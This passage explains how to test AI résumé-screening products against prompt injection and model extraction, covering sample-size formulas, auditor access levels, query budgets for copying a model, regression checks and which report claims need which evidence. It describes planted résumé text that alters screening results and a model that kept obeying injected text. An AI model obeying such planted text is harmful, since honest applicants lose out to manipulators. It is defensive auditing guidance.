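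Submitting the same résumés with and without the attack text reduces the number, because each résumé is then compared with itself. Let d be the share of résumés whose result changes in either direction. To detect the same rise of five percentage points, the tester needs

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

If the attack text moves 5% of résumés from fail to pass and none from pass to fail, a tester needs about 155 résumés. If it moves 7% from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail, she needs about 280. Testing an unstable product therefore takes more résumés, even when the attack has the same average effect.

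A test that finds no significant difference does not prove that the text is harmless. If the estimated effect is two percentage points with a margin of error of eight, the text may raise the pass rate by as much as ten points, a large increase where only 5% of applicants pass. The report should give the margin of error so that readers can see how large the effect could be.

### What prompts, logs and weights add

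A vendor can give testers very different amounts of information. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester gets | Use in a hiring test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Results for résumés she submits | Shows whether planted text changes the result |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Reveals shifts too small to change a grade |
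| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Speeds up the search for wording that works |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data, deployment details and earlier test results | Shows where an attack stopped and what nobody has tested |

In a hiring product, the prompt, the parser's code and the logs mostly belong to the last kind. They are especially useful when an attack fails. With black-box access, the tester can't tell whether the parser dropped the planted text, a filter deleted it, or the model ignored it, but she can find out from the logs. If the parser dropped the text, she has learned nothing about the model, and the attack may start working as soon as the vendor changes its parser.

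Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave unless the tester adds assumptions, such as the 3/n rule's assumption that attempts are independent. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a text would move the answer most, and may find failures that people would be unlikely to try. This advantage is smaller for language models than for image classifiers, because words can't change by tiny amounts, and people still devise some of the best attacks on language models. Even with the weights, researchers can't yet explain a large model's calculations thoroughly enough to prove that a weakness is absent.

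*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing, the simplest kind. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the actual system behaves and the vendor has to reveal less. This argument is strong in hiring, because a tester who had only the weights would never discover that the parser copies white text into the skills field. Many vendors also rent their models and have no weights to share.

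The best way to test a screening product is therefore to run black-box tests on the complete system and give the testers the prompt, the parser's output and the logs to help explain the results. To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest research interfaces, secure rooms at the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements. The logs need extra care because they contain applicants' personal details, but using test accounts with invented applicants would largely avoid this problem. The report has to state what access the testers had, because a lack of successful attacks is much weaker evidence of security if they could only upload a PDF.

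### A failed extraction and its query budget

A failed attempt to copy a model shows only that the testers' methods didn't work within the number of queries they used. If they stop after 500 yes-or-no answers without a good copy, a customer who kept going might still succeed within a week, because Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 answers on average for simple logistic models.

The counting argument guarantees protection against an exact copy only when the attacker gets few answers, such as fewer than 400 yes-or-no answers for a model with 50 parameters of 8 bits each. Above that limit, a failed attempt to copy the model may show only that the testers chose an inefficient method.

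Testers can make the result more useful by measuring fidelity at several query counts. If the copy agrees with the target on 70% of cases after 100 queries, 80% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000, the vendor should expect more queries to produce a better copy. If fidelity levels off at 80%, that method has probably reached its limit, but another method might do better. The report should also give fidelity separately for accepted and rejected applicants.

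### How long a result stays valid

A test result applies to the particular configuration tested. Roy and colleagues note that changing the model, the prompt, the answer format, the screening rules or the permissions can alter the behaviour that justified using the system. In their tests, a warning was enough to protect GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even with added protection. A vendor that replaced the first model with the second could therefore lose its defence even if it kept the same prompt.

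A penetration test report should give the date of the test and identify the versions of the model, prompt and parser. The employer may not hear about every later change to these, particularly when the vendor rents its model from another company. It can check for changes by submitting the same set of invented résumés every week and looking for shifts in the scores. The set should include some résumés with attack text, because a model's resistance to attacks can change while its scores for ordinary résumés stay the same.

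A report can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers find new methods. A vendor that tests only with a fixed set of old attacks would miss the new ones. The upgraded Claude model that CAISI tested was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, but the testers still found new attacks that worked.

### False reassurance and repairable faults

Critics of security testing have good evidence that it can give false reassurance. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed their developers' own tests, and Paradox.ai's penetration tests had missed the McHire fault. Vendors usually choose the scope of a test and pay the testers. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An employer that receives a clean report may stop checking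 rejected applications by hand and end up less secure than if there had been no test.

Testing still finds faults that someone can repair. The repairs at McHire protected every applicant whose record the server would otherwise have exposed, even if other faults remained. A vendor can also reuse successful attacks as regression checks, repeating them after each change to see whether an old fault has returned. If an attack worked 40% of the time before the repair and then fails ten times in a row, the repair probably had an effect, because without one, ten straight failures would happen only 0.6% of the time. For an attack that worked 5% of the time, it takes 59 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%.

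Tests can also help an employer choose between products. In the competition CAISI analysed, attacks that worked against the more resistant models often worked against the weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. A vendor can therefore test its own model with attacks that have succeeded against a strong one.

The reply is a convincing reason to test, but it doesn't justify removing other safeguards after a clean result. The false reassurance comes mainly from reports whose claims go beyond what the testers measured. The table below shows what each claim requires.

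| Claim in a report | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This version has a weakness | One attack that works repeatedly where the unaltered résumé fails, with the model, prompt, parser and file type on record |
| This text raises the pass rate by a stated amount | Unchanged, neutral and attack versions; repeated runs; several jobs; a margin of error calculated from résumés |
| Attacks of this kind work less than 1% of the time | At least 300 independent failures and no successes, with a description of how the testers chose the attacks |
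| The product withstood attackers who knew its defences | Attacks tailored to those defences, with the testers' access, time and number of attempts |
| The detector misses few attacks | A large random sample of unflagged files, checked by hand |
| Planted text does not displace honest applicants | Complete pools with one and with many injectors, compared with repeated rankings of the untouched pool |
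| The testers could not copy the model within a stated budget | The methods, the number and type of answers, and fidelity for accepted and rejected applicants separately |
| The repair works | Enough repeats of the original attack to rule out luck, and a check that honest applicants still pass as often |
| The result still applies | The same model, prompt, parser and rules as in the test, or a new test after the change |
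| Nobody can manipulate this product | No test can support this claim |
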